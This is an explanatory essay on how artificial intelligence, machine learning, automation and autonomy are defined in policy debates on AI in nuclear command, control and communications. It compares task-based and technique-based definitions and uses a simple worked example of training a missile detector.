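# Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, Automation and Autonomy: Definitions in the Debate on Nuclear Risk

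## Nuclear command systems and the four terms in brief

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that warn a state of nuclear attack, help its leaders decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and carry their orders to the forces. These systems have used computers since the Cold War. Since about 2017, a growing number of researchers have asked what artificial intelligence (AI) would do in them, and governments have taken up the question. On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on the risks of AI in NC3. The United Nations press release *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

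Writers on nuclear risk do not all use the terms artificial intelligence, machine learning, automation and autonomy in the same way. For example, part of the US warning system works by fixed rules. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that software raises an alert automatically when sensor data pass a preset threshold, such as a large heat signature or a ballistic trajectory. Whether that software counts as AI depends on the definition used.

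*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), a paper from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, defines AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as systems trained on large datasets, as opposed to systems that run on pre-programmed rules. An attack-warning alarm that follows such rules would therefore not be AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for a wide set of computing techniques that solve problems only human thought could solve before, and includes programs with hand-written rules. Under this definition, the alarm can be AI if telling an attack from a harmless event is a hard enough problem. A policy brief from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN, 2026) defines AI more loosely still, as anything with an algorithm that gives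 a machine somewhat of "a mind of its own".

A treaty banning "AI in nuclear command" might therefore cover the alarm or not, depending on which definition of AI its drafters had in mind. The General Assembly mostly avoided this problem by demanding human control and oversight over all NC3 systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". That demand covers a rule-based alarm whether or not it counts as AI. A ban on AI itself could not avoid the problem this way.

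### From warning to launch order

It is easiest to see what NC3 contains by following one warning through it. The United States has published more about its system than most other nuclear-armed states have. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, works through an imagined Russian first strike.

The process begins when infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket motors. Ground-based radars then find the missiles in flight. US practice calls for confirmation by at least two different types of sensor, known as dual phenomenology. According to Saltini and colleagues, the system triggers an alert only when two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Hays suggests that the satellites' indications alone might be enough to wake the president. The two accounts may describe different steps, but much of the procedure is classified, so outsiders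 cannot be sure.

The next step is assessment. Software merges the sensor feeds and calculates where each missile is heading and when it will arrive, while analysts check the result against other intelligence. Officers at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and elsewhere join a threat conference, a scripted call in which they judge whether the warning is real. They may have only 15 to 30 minutes in an intercontinental attack, and only a few minutes if a missile comes from a nearby submarine.

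If the signs of attack grow firmer, the president, the secretary of defense and the head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, join a second conference. In this advice stage, the president's advisers draw on prepared strike plans, which planners can adapt to the crisis, and decision-support software displays the options with their likely consequences. The president alone makes the decision. He proves his identity with codes from a card he keeps on or near him and picks an option.

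Once a person has decided, the Pentagon's command center uses software to quickly compose an emergency action message, which is a short encrypted order. The order goes out over several channels at once, including satellites and aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submarines under water. The crews operating the weapons check that the order is authentic, and two people must act together to carry it out. Most US weapons also have electronic locks that open only with the right code. Bombers can still turn back after take-off, but land-based missiles cannot be recalled after launch.

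Machines already do part of the work at most of these stages. Saltini and colleagues insist that the software does not make "autonomous launch decisions". It processes information, suggests options and carries out what people have authorised. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that the launch decision is meant to be the culmination of a long process with many interdependent systems. The assurance is therefore narrower than it sounds, because a rule that protects only the final decision does not cover the alarm, the threat assessment or the list of options.

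The importance of the early stages depends on when a state plans to fire. Under a launch on warning policy, a state retaliates on the basis of warning data, before the attacker's weapons have exploded, so sensors and their software supply nearly all the evidence its leader will have. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, note that the US defense and state departments tend to call this option "launch under attack". Hays uses that term for waiting until the first detonations. He adds that Washington deliberately keeps its intentions ambiguous.

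Researchers in this field also often refer to strategic stability. Both SIPRI reports use the term to mean a condition in which no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up its nuclear force. Researchers tend to judge new technology by its effect on strategic stability, so they look well beyond the chain just described. For example, if AI helped one country find another's missile submarines, the second country might fear for its ability to retaliate, even if neither used AI in its own command system.

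### Where the system begins and ends

States define NC3 differently. Su and colleagues report that in US usage the term covers the infrastructures responsible for situational awareness, planning, decision making, and the direction and management of forces, while in China it refers primarily to the software and applications of technical command-and-control systems. Their source for the Chinese usage is the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research body at the US Air Force's university, so this is an American reading of Chinese practice, not Beijing's own definition. If it is right, the two governments could sign the same sentence about "AI in NC3" and mean different things by it. For example, an American official might think the sentence covers a warning satellite when a Chinese official does not.

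American usage also varies. Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, separates nuclear command and control (NC2), the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, from NC3, the means of exercising it. He assigns the five functions of planning, monitoring, decision making, force direction and force management to NC2, whereas Saltini and colleagues assign them to NC3. They also cite an estimate of more than 200 ground, space and airborne systems in the US architecture, many of which also serve conventional forces. Shanahan doubts that any official description captures everything that feeds into that architecture. An image-recognition program or a language model in an ordinary intelligence office could shape what a president is told without being part of NC3.

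This helps to explain a disagreement over whether AI is already being integrated into nuclear command systems. In July 2025 Saltini and colleagues thought it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI was under way. Two months later Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state even intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. Both had read the same testimony by the head of Strategic Command, who said that his command would use AI to speed up human decision making. They disagree partly because Shanahan's claim covers only direct integration, and partly because they differ in what they are willing to infer. Saltini and colleagues rely on partnerships between AI companies and the US nuclear weapons laboratories, which show interest but are not evidence of AI inside a command system. Official sources rarely settle such questions. SIPRI (2026) had to supplement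 them with technical, media and industry reports when it surveyed AI in the nuclear systems of China, India and the United States.

One response is to use a wider term. Boulanin and colleagues write of "nuclear weapon systems", which they define broadly to cover warheads, the missiles or aircraft that deliver them, command and control, early warning, and intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. This avoids having to decide whether a radar is part of NC3. States that have renounced nuclear weapons have lately done something similar by naming early warning separately. On 4 December 2026 the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons warned about AI in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026). But a wider scope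 takes in more ordinary military equipment, which makes nuclear-armed states less likely to accept limits on everything it covers.

### Four overlapping terms

In plain words, the four terms mean roughly this:

- **Artificial intelligence** is computing that solves problems once thought to need human thought, though some authors keep the name for systems trained on data.
- **Machine learning** is a way of building software by fitting it to data instead of writing out its rules by hand.
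- **Automation** means having a machine carry out a task that a person would otherwise do.
- **Autonomy** is a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input once someone has activated it; some authors add that the machine must choose between courses of action.

The four terms overlap because they describe different aspects of a system. Machine learning describes how engineers made the software. Automation describes whether a person or a machine does the work, and autonomy describes how much the machine does without a person. AI, in the broad sense, describes the difficulty of the problem. One system can therefore fit several of the terms or only one.

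The launch alarm is automated but does not use machine learning. It runs without human input, which makes it autonomous under the definition that Boulanin and colleagues adopt, though they acknowledge that others reserve the word for machines that make decisions in more sophisticated ways. A program trained on past radar data to tell warheads from decoys would use machine learning and count as AI under any definition. If it only showed its result to an analyst, it would have little autonomy, since nothing would happen until the analyst acted. The software that composes launch messages automates a clerk's task but starts only after a human decision.

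Newer products make the terms harder to distinguish. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command Control Communications* (2025) describes a move from narrow, single-task AI to "agentic" tools that plan and carry out long sequences of tasks autonomously. Because these tools combine machine learning and autonomy, people can easily start using "AI" for both.

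The differences between these terms affect what a rule would prohibit. A ban on machine learning in nuclear command would permit a hand-written program that fired missiles whenever an alarm went off. A ban on autonomous launch would prohibit that program, but it would permit a trained classifier that gave the president false information about an attack and left the launch decision to him.

### The researchers and their vocabulary

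Most of these definitions come from a small group of institutions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published the 2020 and 2025 studies by Boulanin, Su and their colleagues. Another is the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva. RAND, an American research organisation with a long history in nuclear strategy, published an early study of AI and the risk of nuclear war by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn in 2018. The European Leadership Network in London and the Institute for Security and Technology in the United States both study AI in NC3 specifically. The Arms Control Association in Washington published Shanahan's article.

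People and definitions move between these bodies. Alice Saltini wrote the European Leadership Network's 2023 report *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, which covers the five long-established nuclear powers and ends with a glossary of key terms. She later co-wrote the Institute for Security and Technology's primer. For its 2020 study, SIPRI held workshops in Europe, Asia and New York that brought together AI specialists, nuclear strategists and regional security experts.

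The contrast between hand-written rules and learning from data came into the nuclear debate from computer science. Much of the rest of the vocabulary came from the argument over conventional autonomous weapons, which governments have discussed since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Boulanin and colleagues, for example, based their definition of autonomy on one by Andrew Williams in a 2015 NATO volume on autonomous systems, and took their scheme for classifying such systems from SIPRI's own 2017 study of autonomy in weapons. Su and colleagues find that the same weapons talks have shaped the nuclear debate over human control.

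Definitions from the weapons talks fit nuclear command systems imperfectly. The talks concentrate on machines that select and attack targets in battle, and on the harm they might do to people there. In the US nuclear system, military staffs select and vet the targets long before a crisis. Shanahan worries about an earlier step in the chain, when the leader is told about an attack, and about how much of that account a machine has put together. A definition written for weapons that choose their own targets would not cover the launch alarm, because the alarm doesn't attack anything.

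## Artificial intelligence defined by task and by technique

Artificial intelligence can be defined by task or by technique. Under a task definition, a system is AI if it does something that used to take human thought. Under a technique definition, it is AI if engineers built it in a particular way, which today usually means training it on data. A modern image-recognition program meets both definitions. Software that does a demanding job by following written rules, such as the launch alarm, is harder to classify because it usually meets only the task definition. Nuclear command systems have relied on such software for decades.

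### Definitions by task

The American computer scientist John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, according to *Artificial Intelligence Definitions* (2020), a short glossary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). His best-known definition is "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines". In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) describes intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He answers "Not yet" to the question of whether there is a solid definition of intelligence that does not refer to human intelligence.

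McCarthy's definition does not limit AI to any particular method. His list of the branches of AI includes logical inference, planning, searching through large numbers of possible moves, and learning from experience. The definition also covers expert systems, which engineers build by interviewing specialists and writing their knowledge into a program. One of the first was MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and suggested treatments. McCarthy reports that it did better than medical students or practising doctors, provided its users kept to its limits. For example, the program contained nothing about patients, hospitals or death. He counts MYCIN as AI even though its knowledge came from interviews rather than training data.

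He describes another kind of expert system that combines several sources of information to put a case into one of a fixed set of categories. His example is a program that advises whether to accept a credit card purchase. A program that combined satellite and radar data to label an event "attack" or "no attack" would fit the same description.

Other task definitions explicitly compare machines with people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes a second formulation by McCarthy, about machines whose behaviour "would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". It also quotes Marvin Minsky, another early AI researcher, on things that "would require intelligence if done by men".

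SIPRI defines AI by task and does not limit which techniques count. Boulanin (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, calls AI a "catch-all term" for computational techniques that solve "complex, seemingly abstract problems that had previously yielded only to human cognition". Boulanin and colleagues repeated the wording in 2020.

Governments have adopted similar language. The United States developed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), a non-binding set of principles. Thirty-two states had endorsed it by 1 November 2023, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). The endorsing states acknowledge that people interpret the concept in a range of ways, but state that "for the purpose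 of this Declaration" AI may mean "the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence".

The definition gives five examples: recognising patterns, learning from experience, drawing conclusions, making predictions and generating recommendations. Learning is only one of them, so a system can qualify as AI without it. Software that draws up strike options for a president would count because it generates recommendations, however its makers built it. The launch alarm is a less clear case, because one government could argue that it draws a conclusion from sensor data, and another could reply that checking whether a number has passed a threshold takes no intelligence.

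Defining AI by task makes this kind of dispute hard to avoid, because there is no agreed measure of intelligence. McCarthy did not think "Is this machine intelligent or not?" was a yes-or-no question, and he was content to call some programs "somewhat intelligent". That is a reasonable position for a scientist, but the parties to a treaty have to decide whether it covers a given system.

Small changes in wording matter too. Saltini describes AI in three ways in her 2023 report, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*. In the introduction, AI covers methods by which machines "mimic how humans think". Later it means "computerised processes that emulate tasks traditionally performed by humans", and in the glossary it is "the simulation of human intelligence processes by machines".

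These three wordings are not equivalent. A program that predicts where a missile will land by solving equations of motion fits the second, because people used to do that sort of calculation. It may not fit the other two, because it does not imitate the way an analyst thinks. McCarthy would have objected to those two, since he held that AI is about simulating human intelligence "sometimes but not always or even usually". The second wording, by contrast, is so broad that it comes close to the ordinary meaning of automation.

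### Definitions by technique

Mennesson and Harjani give the clearest definition of AI by technique in the nuclear debate. They distinguish trained systems from pre-programmed ones and add that the trained systems "enable predictive or generative outputs". The definition appears in their commentary on General Assembly resolution 80/23, and they do not attribute it to the resolution.

The dangers they go on to describe show why they draw the line there. An adversary might tamper with the training data so that a warning system ignores certain threats. A model might also hallucinate, producing false output as if it were fact. A fixed rule has no training data to corrupt, though it can still be wrong in other ways.

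Two further conditions in the definition could cause trouble in a legal text. First, the datasets must be "large", but Mennesson and Harjani point out that little training data exists for nuclear command systems. They would presumably count a program trained on a small collection of recorded missile launches as AI, but their definition does not quite cover it. Second, the outputs must be predictive or generative. A trained program that steered a missile would produce neither a forecast nor a text, so its owner might argue that the definition did not cover it.

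Some definitions combine the two approaches. Stanford HAI defines intelligence partly as the ability to learn, and concludes that a fully pre-programmed factory robot is "flexible, accurate, and consistent but not intelligent". This reads like a task definition, but because it requires learning, it excludes much of what a technique definition excludes. Stanford HAI's glossary also explains the change in usage, noting that much AI research has consisted of people programming machines to do clever things such as playing chess, whereas the emphasis today is on machines that learn.

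The narrow meaning is therefore close to what many people now mean by AI. Saltini observed in 2023 that people mostly associated AI with deep learning, the form of machine learning behind today's language models. Boulanin and colleagues noted in 2020 that when companies and governments talked about investing in AI, they mainly meant machine learning. However, Boulanin wrote in 2019 that many cutting-edge AI applications used no machine learning and still relied on expert knowledge that people had coded by hand.

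The Institute for Security and Technology's technical primer of September 2025 shows how easily the two meanings of AI can be confused. Its glossary has entries for "AI agent" and "multi-agent system" but none for AI. In the main text, Sylvia Mishra and Philip Reiner write that AI for specific tasks may use "rule-based approaches", and they describe missile early warning as relying on "rule-based AI". Both statements use the broad meaning. But the sentence about early warning appears under the heading "Traditional Machine Learning", and elsewhere they write that AI of this type "requires extensive training", which hand-written rules do not. The primer therefore leaves it unclear whether the early-warning AI it describes is machine learning.

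The table compares the definitions by their treatment of rule-based warning software.

| Source | Operative words | Family | Does rule-based warning software count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy (2007) | "making intelligent machines" | Task | Yes, if the job takes intelligence; expert systems count |
| Boulanin and colleagues (2020) | "problems that had previously yielded only to human cognition" | Task | Yes, if the problem was hard enough |
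| Stanford HAI (2020) | "the ability to learn and perform suitable techniques" | Mixed | No, if people programmed all of it in advance |
| *Political Declaration* (2023) | "tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence" | Task | Open to argument |
| *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023) | "the simulation of human intelligence processes by machines" | Task | Yes; Saltini lists rule-based systems among AI techniques |
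| Institute for Security and Technology (2025) | No general definition; narrow AI performs "specific tasks within well-defined parameters" | Task | Yes, explicitly |
| Mennesson and Harjani (2026) | "systems trained on large datasets" | Technique | No |

### The moving frontier

People tend to call the newest computer technology "AI" and to stop calling it that once it is common. In Boulanin's words, "the frontier of AI is always moving", and what counts as AI today may be normal software in the near future.

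Researchers once treated chess as a central test of machine intelligence. By 2007 a machine that played at master level could be bought for a few hundred dollars. McCarthy found only "some AI" in such machines, because they won mainly by examining hundreds of thousands of positions. In the same text, he complained that programs for the board game Go played very badly. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

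This habit of speech becomes a legal problem when a rule uses a task definition. Suppose a treaty banned AI from assessing nuclear attacks and used SIPRI's phrase about problems that "previously" only human cognition could solve. The phrase contains no date. If "previously" meant before the treaty, any program already doing the job when states signed would be exempt. If it meant before there were computers, much of the calculating software in a command center would always count as AI. If officials followed ordinary usage, the ban would cover less each year, without any amendment, as programs became routine and people stopped calling them AI. Each government could choose the reading that suited its equipment.

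The Political Declaration's definition is somewhat more stable over time. Whether a task "would otherwise require human intelligence" does not depend on how long machines have been doing it, so a fifty-year-old program can count as AI as easily as a new one. But opinions about which tasks require intelligence also change, as they did with chess.

Authors who write about the past often apply the term "AI" to older technology that is no longer usually called AI. Boulanin and colleagues discuss American and Soviet command systems from the 1960s under a heading about how AI became part of nuclear deterrence, but their text mostly calls the technology "automation". Saltini uses "AI automation" for missile targeting and guidance in that period. An engineer who now regards that software as ordinary would find it strange to hear that nuclear forces have used AI for sixty years. Both descriptions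 can be correct because they rely on different definitions of AI.

Definitions by technique, unlike definitions by task, can become outdated when engineers adopt a new technique. Most large language models use a design called the transformer, and Saltini points out that a more effective design might replace it. A ban that named transformers would then lose its effect. Mennesson and Harjani's phrase would still apply, because the new models would presumably still learn from large datasets. It would stop applying only if engineers found a method that needed little data, which a task definition would cover from the start.

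### Narrow and general AI

Writers also divide AI by the range of tasks a system can do. Narrow AI performs particular tasks, such as recognising objects in images or translating text. General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), would match or exceed a person's ability to make sense of the world. The distinction does not depend on technique. An expert system with hand-written rules is narrow, and so is a trained program that can only identify submarines.

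Boulanin and colleagues limited their 2020 study to narrow AI. They described narrow systems as brittle, meaning that the systems work reliably only for the tasks and surroundings their makers intended. They thought general AI would probably stay "in the realm of science fiction for the foreseeable future", and wrote that even the most optimistic researchers admitted this.

Later developments have weakened that forecast. Five years after it was made, the Institute for Security and Technology also left general AI out of its primer, but only to keep a workshop focused. Mishra and Reiner called the potential for such advances "real". As of late 2026, a single language model can translate, write software, interpret photographs and operate other programs through a long series of steps. People still dispute whether this amounts to general AI, partly because they do not agree on how to test whether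 a system can make sense of the world.

Large language models are not narrow in the older sense. Mishra and Reiner write that narrow models cannot transfer knowledge from one domain to another, whereas Saltini credits large language models with "general-purpose flexibility". She also describes foundation models, which developers train once on a massive dataset and then adapt to specialised tasks. In 2007 McCarthy wrote that programs did not understand language well enough to learn much by reading, but language models now acquire most of their abilities from text.

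Dividing AI into narrow and general therefore leaves out the systems that now attract the most attention. If a rule covered only narrow AI as SIPRI described it in 2020, a government could argue that a language model advising its officers was exempt. It could argue the same about a rule covering only general AI, on the grounds that general AI did not yet exist.

Generality is also a poor measure of danger. Saltini considers general-purpose models the greatest threat to strategic stability, but she warns that specialised systems can be very risky too. Her example is a program that analyses satellite images, gives no insight into its reasoning and sometimes reports things that are not there. Mishra and Reiner wrote in 2025 that the AI going into nuclear command systems was still narrow. If they are right, a rule covering only general-purpose models would not have applied to any of the AI then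 entering those systems.

### Old risks, new risks and ordinary software

The main argument for a broad definition is that many of the dangers do not depend on machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, discusses a false alarm of November 1979, when a training tape ended up in an operational US warning computer. The article argues that an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the exercise for an attack, because a realistic tape contains the same data a real attack would produce. Someone had to look beyond the sensors to find the error. The same reasoning applies to any program that works only from sensor data, whether engineers trained it or wrote its rules by hand.

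Launch systems are the most serious case. In 1985, decades before deep learning became practical, the Soviet Union deployed Perimetr, an automated command system meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack destroyed the leadership. A definition of AI based on technique would leave out a similar system built today from written rules.

Critics usually object that a broad definition of AI covers too much. The 2025 article describes machine learning as "just another way of programming" computers, and since nuclear forces use computers everywhere, they could in principle use AI everywhere too. Its example of a harmless use is auto-complete in a word processor, which staff in nuclear command organisations almost certainly use to write reports, without objection.

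Governments are unlikely to accept a ban this broad. Mennesson and Harjani report that France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected even to the non-binding resolution 80/23 because its text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3.

But auto-complete is also a problem for the narrow definition. Some versions look up words in a list, but others use a model trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, and those meet every condition that Mennesson and Harjani set. So does predictive maintenance, in which a program learns from past equipment failures which parts to replace next. The 2025 article lists this among the uses where AI may well be helpful. A technique definition is therefore narrower only in that it leaves out hand-written software, including the dangerous kind, and it still groups harmless trained software with the rest.

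The better argument for defining AI by technique is that it directs attention to new problems. Saltini thinks it unhelpful to compare the rule-based systems already in NC3 with deep learning, because they differ so much. Deep-learning models are hard to interpret and can produce false results with confidence. She also found "general confusion" among policy experts about what AI is. A government's claim that it has used AI safely in its nuclear forces for decades may be true of rule-based software without being evidence that language models are safe.

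Saltini's own proposal avoids choosing between these definitions by using AI in the broad sense and setting a stricter rule for one technique in certain systems. The five long-established nuclear powers would suspend the introduction of high-risk deep-learning models into the parts of NC3 where a failure would matter most. Saltini identifies these parts by ranking uses of AI according to their possible impact, which is moderate for analysing sensor data, high for suggesting courses of action in a crisis, and highest for autonomous retaliation. For other AI, the five states would commit to keeping people in control of nuclear decisions.

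This is more promising than a ban on AI under either definition. It would not restrict auto-complete. It would cover a rule-based launch system, but only through the commitment to human control, since the suspension applies only to deep learning. States would also have to agree on the ranking. A government that relies on early warning to launch before an attack arrives might not accept that sensor analysis is only of moderate importance.

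Systems that mix techniques would still be hard to classify. Suppose a trained model estimates the probability that a flash of heat comes from a missile, and a hand-written rule in ordinary software sounds the alarm whenever the estimate passes 90 per cent. A drafter who wanted to regulate only trained systems would have to decide whether the trained model makes the whole alarm system AI.

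## How machine learning differs from written rules

A missile alarm can follow rules that people wrote, or it can be fitted to recordings of launches and harmless events. Both kinds may do the same job, but the source of their behaviour affects how people can inspect and test them.

### From examples to a working detector

Suppose an alarm follows the rule "alert if two sensors report heat above X". Whoever writes this rule has to know that missile engines are hot, decide that two sensors are enough, and choose X. Anyone who reads the code can see these choices, and if X is too low, an engineer can raise it. *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 SIPRI background paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh, describes such systems as predictable and transparent. However, people must keep updating the rules to fit new situations.

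Some tasks are too hard to write rules for. Boulanin's 2019 primer for SIPRI gives the example of telling pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, a difference that is hard to express mathematically. Target recognition in air defence poses a similar problem. The software recognises targets by comparing them with a library of signatures, and Boulanin and colleagues report that designers using traditional methods need data on each target against every conceivable background and in all weathers.

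Training starts with examples. For a missile detector, each example would be a set of sensor readings and a label saying whether a missile caused them. The engineers then choose a model, which is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A very small model, invented here for illustration, might use only the heat of a bright spot (h) and its speed across the image (v), both scaled from 0 to 1:

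s = a × h + b × v + c

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The parameters are a, b and c. The result, p, is the model's estimate of the probability that the spot is a missile, and it always lies between 0 and 1. If all three parameters start at zero, p is initially 0.5 for every reading.

The training program then measures the error, commonly as −ln(p) if the example is a missile and −ln(1 − p) if it is not. This penalty is close to zero when the model gives the correct answer a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. After each example, the program adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the penalty. In the simplest version, it adds (y − p) × h to a, (y − p) × v to b, and (y − p) to c, where y is 1 for a missile and 0 for anything else.

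Suppose the first example is a missile with a heat of 0.8 and a speed of 0.9. The model gives it 0.5, so the program raises a to 0.40, b to 0.45 and c to 0.50. The next example is a forest fire, which is hotter (0.9) but hardly moves (0.1). The model gives it 0.71, which is far too high, and the correction changes a to −0.24, b to 0.38 and c to −0.21. If the program scored the same examples again, the missile would get 0.48 and the fire 0.40. Speed now counts for more than heat because the program adjusted the parameters to reduce the error, not because anyone wrote a rule about fires. Real training repeats these small corrections over thousands or millions of examples.

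Engineers then test the detector on examples left out of its training, since a model can do well on familiar examples and badly on others. They also choose how high p must be before the alarm sounds. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed missiles. In service, the detector applies its parameters to new readings, which is called inference. Boulanin warns that the word "learning" invites a misleading comparison with people, because the machine only finds statistical relationships in past data.

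The line between a written rule and a trained model is not always sharp. An engineer could choose X in the heat rule by trying many values on recorded launches and keeping the one that gave the fewest errors. The finished code would look like a hand-written rule, although the value of X was fitted to data.

### Frozen systems and systems that keep learning

A frozen system's parameters stop changing before it enters service, while a system with continuing learning still updates its parameters from new data. Chernavskikh mentions that some models keep adjusting their parameters after deployment, but many policy texts omit this distinction.

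Mishra and Reiner write in their 2025 primer that the kind of AI now entering nuclear command systems can learn from its environment and improve, but that it often needs retraining when its environment changes. A system that learns from its environment changes while in service, whereas one that needs retraining probably stays fixed until it is retrained. One of their examples of machine learning is Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 sensors for NORAD, the US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. They do not say whether Pathfinder keeps learning in service.

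A test result applies only to the parameters that engineers tested. A detector that passes a test in January and keeps learning may be better or worse by June, whereas a frozen detector will still have the same parameters. For example, years of quiet readings might push the learning detector's parameters towards treating every hot spot as harmless.

Even a frozen system may not perform steadily, because sensors age and adversaries build new missiles, so the readings gradually become less like the training examples. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) calls this "distribution shift" or "model drift". In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) list drift separately from adaptivity, which they define as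 a shift in a system's behaviour in response to new inputs. Retraining can correct drift, but engineers then have to test the new version.

A definition can depend on this distinction without mentioning it. One influential definition of autonomous weapons requires a system to expand its capabilities beyond human expectations without human intervention, which a system that no longer learns could hardly do. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that thresholds like this exclude most of the systems armed forces already use.

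Language models are harder to classify as fixed or still learning. Developers normally freeze a model's parameters before releasing it, but the model may still use stored documents or notes from earlier sessions. Mishra and Reiner expect this kind of memory to become part of military AI systems. A frozen model could give different advice from one week to the next because its notes had changed. If states banned continuing learning in nuclear systems, they would have to decide whether the ban covered changes to memory as well as to parameters.

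### Neural networks and language models

A neural network arranges many small formulas like the one above in layers, with the results of one layer becoming the inputs of the next. Deep learning uses networks with many layers. Boulanin explains that an image-recognition network combines simple features, such as corners and contours, into more complex ones, such as a person. Training follows the same steps as for the small model but adjusts far more parameters.

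A neural network is not always better than a simpler model. *Threat determination for radiation detection from the Remote Sensing Laboratory* (2019), a paper written for the US nuclear security agency, compared a simple linear model with a small neural network. The linear model was good enough in many cases, but in others the non-linear network did far better. Machine learning also includes methods that don't use neural networks, such as the decision tree, which turns training data into a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read.

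Language models are very large neural networks. They learn to predict the next word in a passage, and the actual next word serves as the correct answer, so people do not have to label the examples. Adapting a finished model to a specialised task is called fine-tuning. Chernavskikh notes that this takes much less data than the first stage of training, so developers can change what a model does fairly cheaply.

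He also reports that models of this size typically have billions of parameters, whereas the missile detector above has three. Both are machine learning, but a statement that is true of one may be false of the other, which is a common problem with general claims about the risks of machine learning in nuclear forces.

### Opacity, unfamiliar inputs and scarce data

Boulanin and colleagues concluded in 2020 that machine-learning algorithms were too unpredictable for nuclear command and control, and that rule-based software would be enough to automate it further. They and other arms-control researchers gave several reasons for caution about trained systems, most of which still apply, though not always in their original form.

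One difference is that machine learning can be opaque. In 2019 Boulanin wrote that hand-written systems were transparent to anyone who examined the code, whereas a deep neural network was a "black box". People could see its inputs and outputs but struggled to understand the calculation in between. This is still broadly true of large networks. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in 2025 that even experts often could not fully explain a system's outputs. According to Chernavskikh, researchers at Russia's defence ministry regard the lack of transparency as one of the main obstacles to using AI in the country's Strategic Rocket Forces.

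The term "black box" is now too strong for machine learning models. Researchers have begun to identify meaningful features inside large language models, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the models used in weapons "partially opaque". Learned models are also not always harder to understand than written rules. A detector with three parameters is not opaque, and some hand-written software is too large for anyone to understand completely. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) notes that the F-35 fighter runs on more than 20 million lines of code. It also describes how eight F-22 fighters lost their navigation in 2007 because of a software fault triggered by crossing the International Date Line.

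Large neural networks are even harder to correct than large written programs. Once engineers find a fault like the F-22's, they can correct the lines of code that caused it. A network's mistake may depend on thousands of parameters, and changing them can alter its answers to other inputs.

Researchers also worried that trained systems would fail on unfamiliar inputs. Boulanin and colleagues cited an experiment in which changes too small for people to see caused an image-recognition system to mislabel objects, for example mistaking a lion for a car. In a 2025 SIPRI paper, *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer still count this brittleness among the main limits of military AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

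But rule-based systems also often perform poorly in new situations, according to Horowitz and colleagues, because they can only follow the rules they have. Engineers can foresee these failures more easily than those of a large network. They can tell from the heat rule that a sufficiently hot fire will set off the alarm if two sensors detect it, but they cannot read a network's parameters in the same way to find out which fires it would misclassify.

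Boulanin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that systems trained with machine learning lacked basic common sense, and that computer vision only found correlations between pixels. This is still a fair description of a small detector trained only on sensor readings, but it is no longer true of machine learning in general, given the abilities of large language models. These models can still make serious mistakes, but a general lack of common sense does not explain which ones.

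The shortage of data has changed the least. Horowitz and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that nobody has data on what preparations for a pre-emptive nuclear attack look like, which is a problem for writing rules as well as for training a model. Chernavskikh made a similar point in 2024 about software that would advise leaders. There have been few nuclear crises to learn from, and even fewer took place in conditions like today's, with several nuclear rivals.

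Engineers have found ways to work with less real data, including fine-tuning and simulation. The radiation detectors in the 2019 study learned from simulated readings and performed well on measured ones. *Learning to Detect with Constant False Alarm Rate* (2022), a technical paper on training detectors, describes inserting artificial targets into recordings of real noise as standard practice. Engineers could do the same with artificial missiles.

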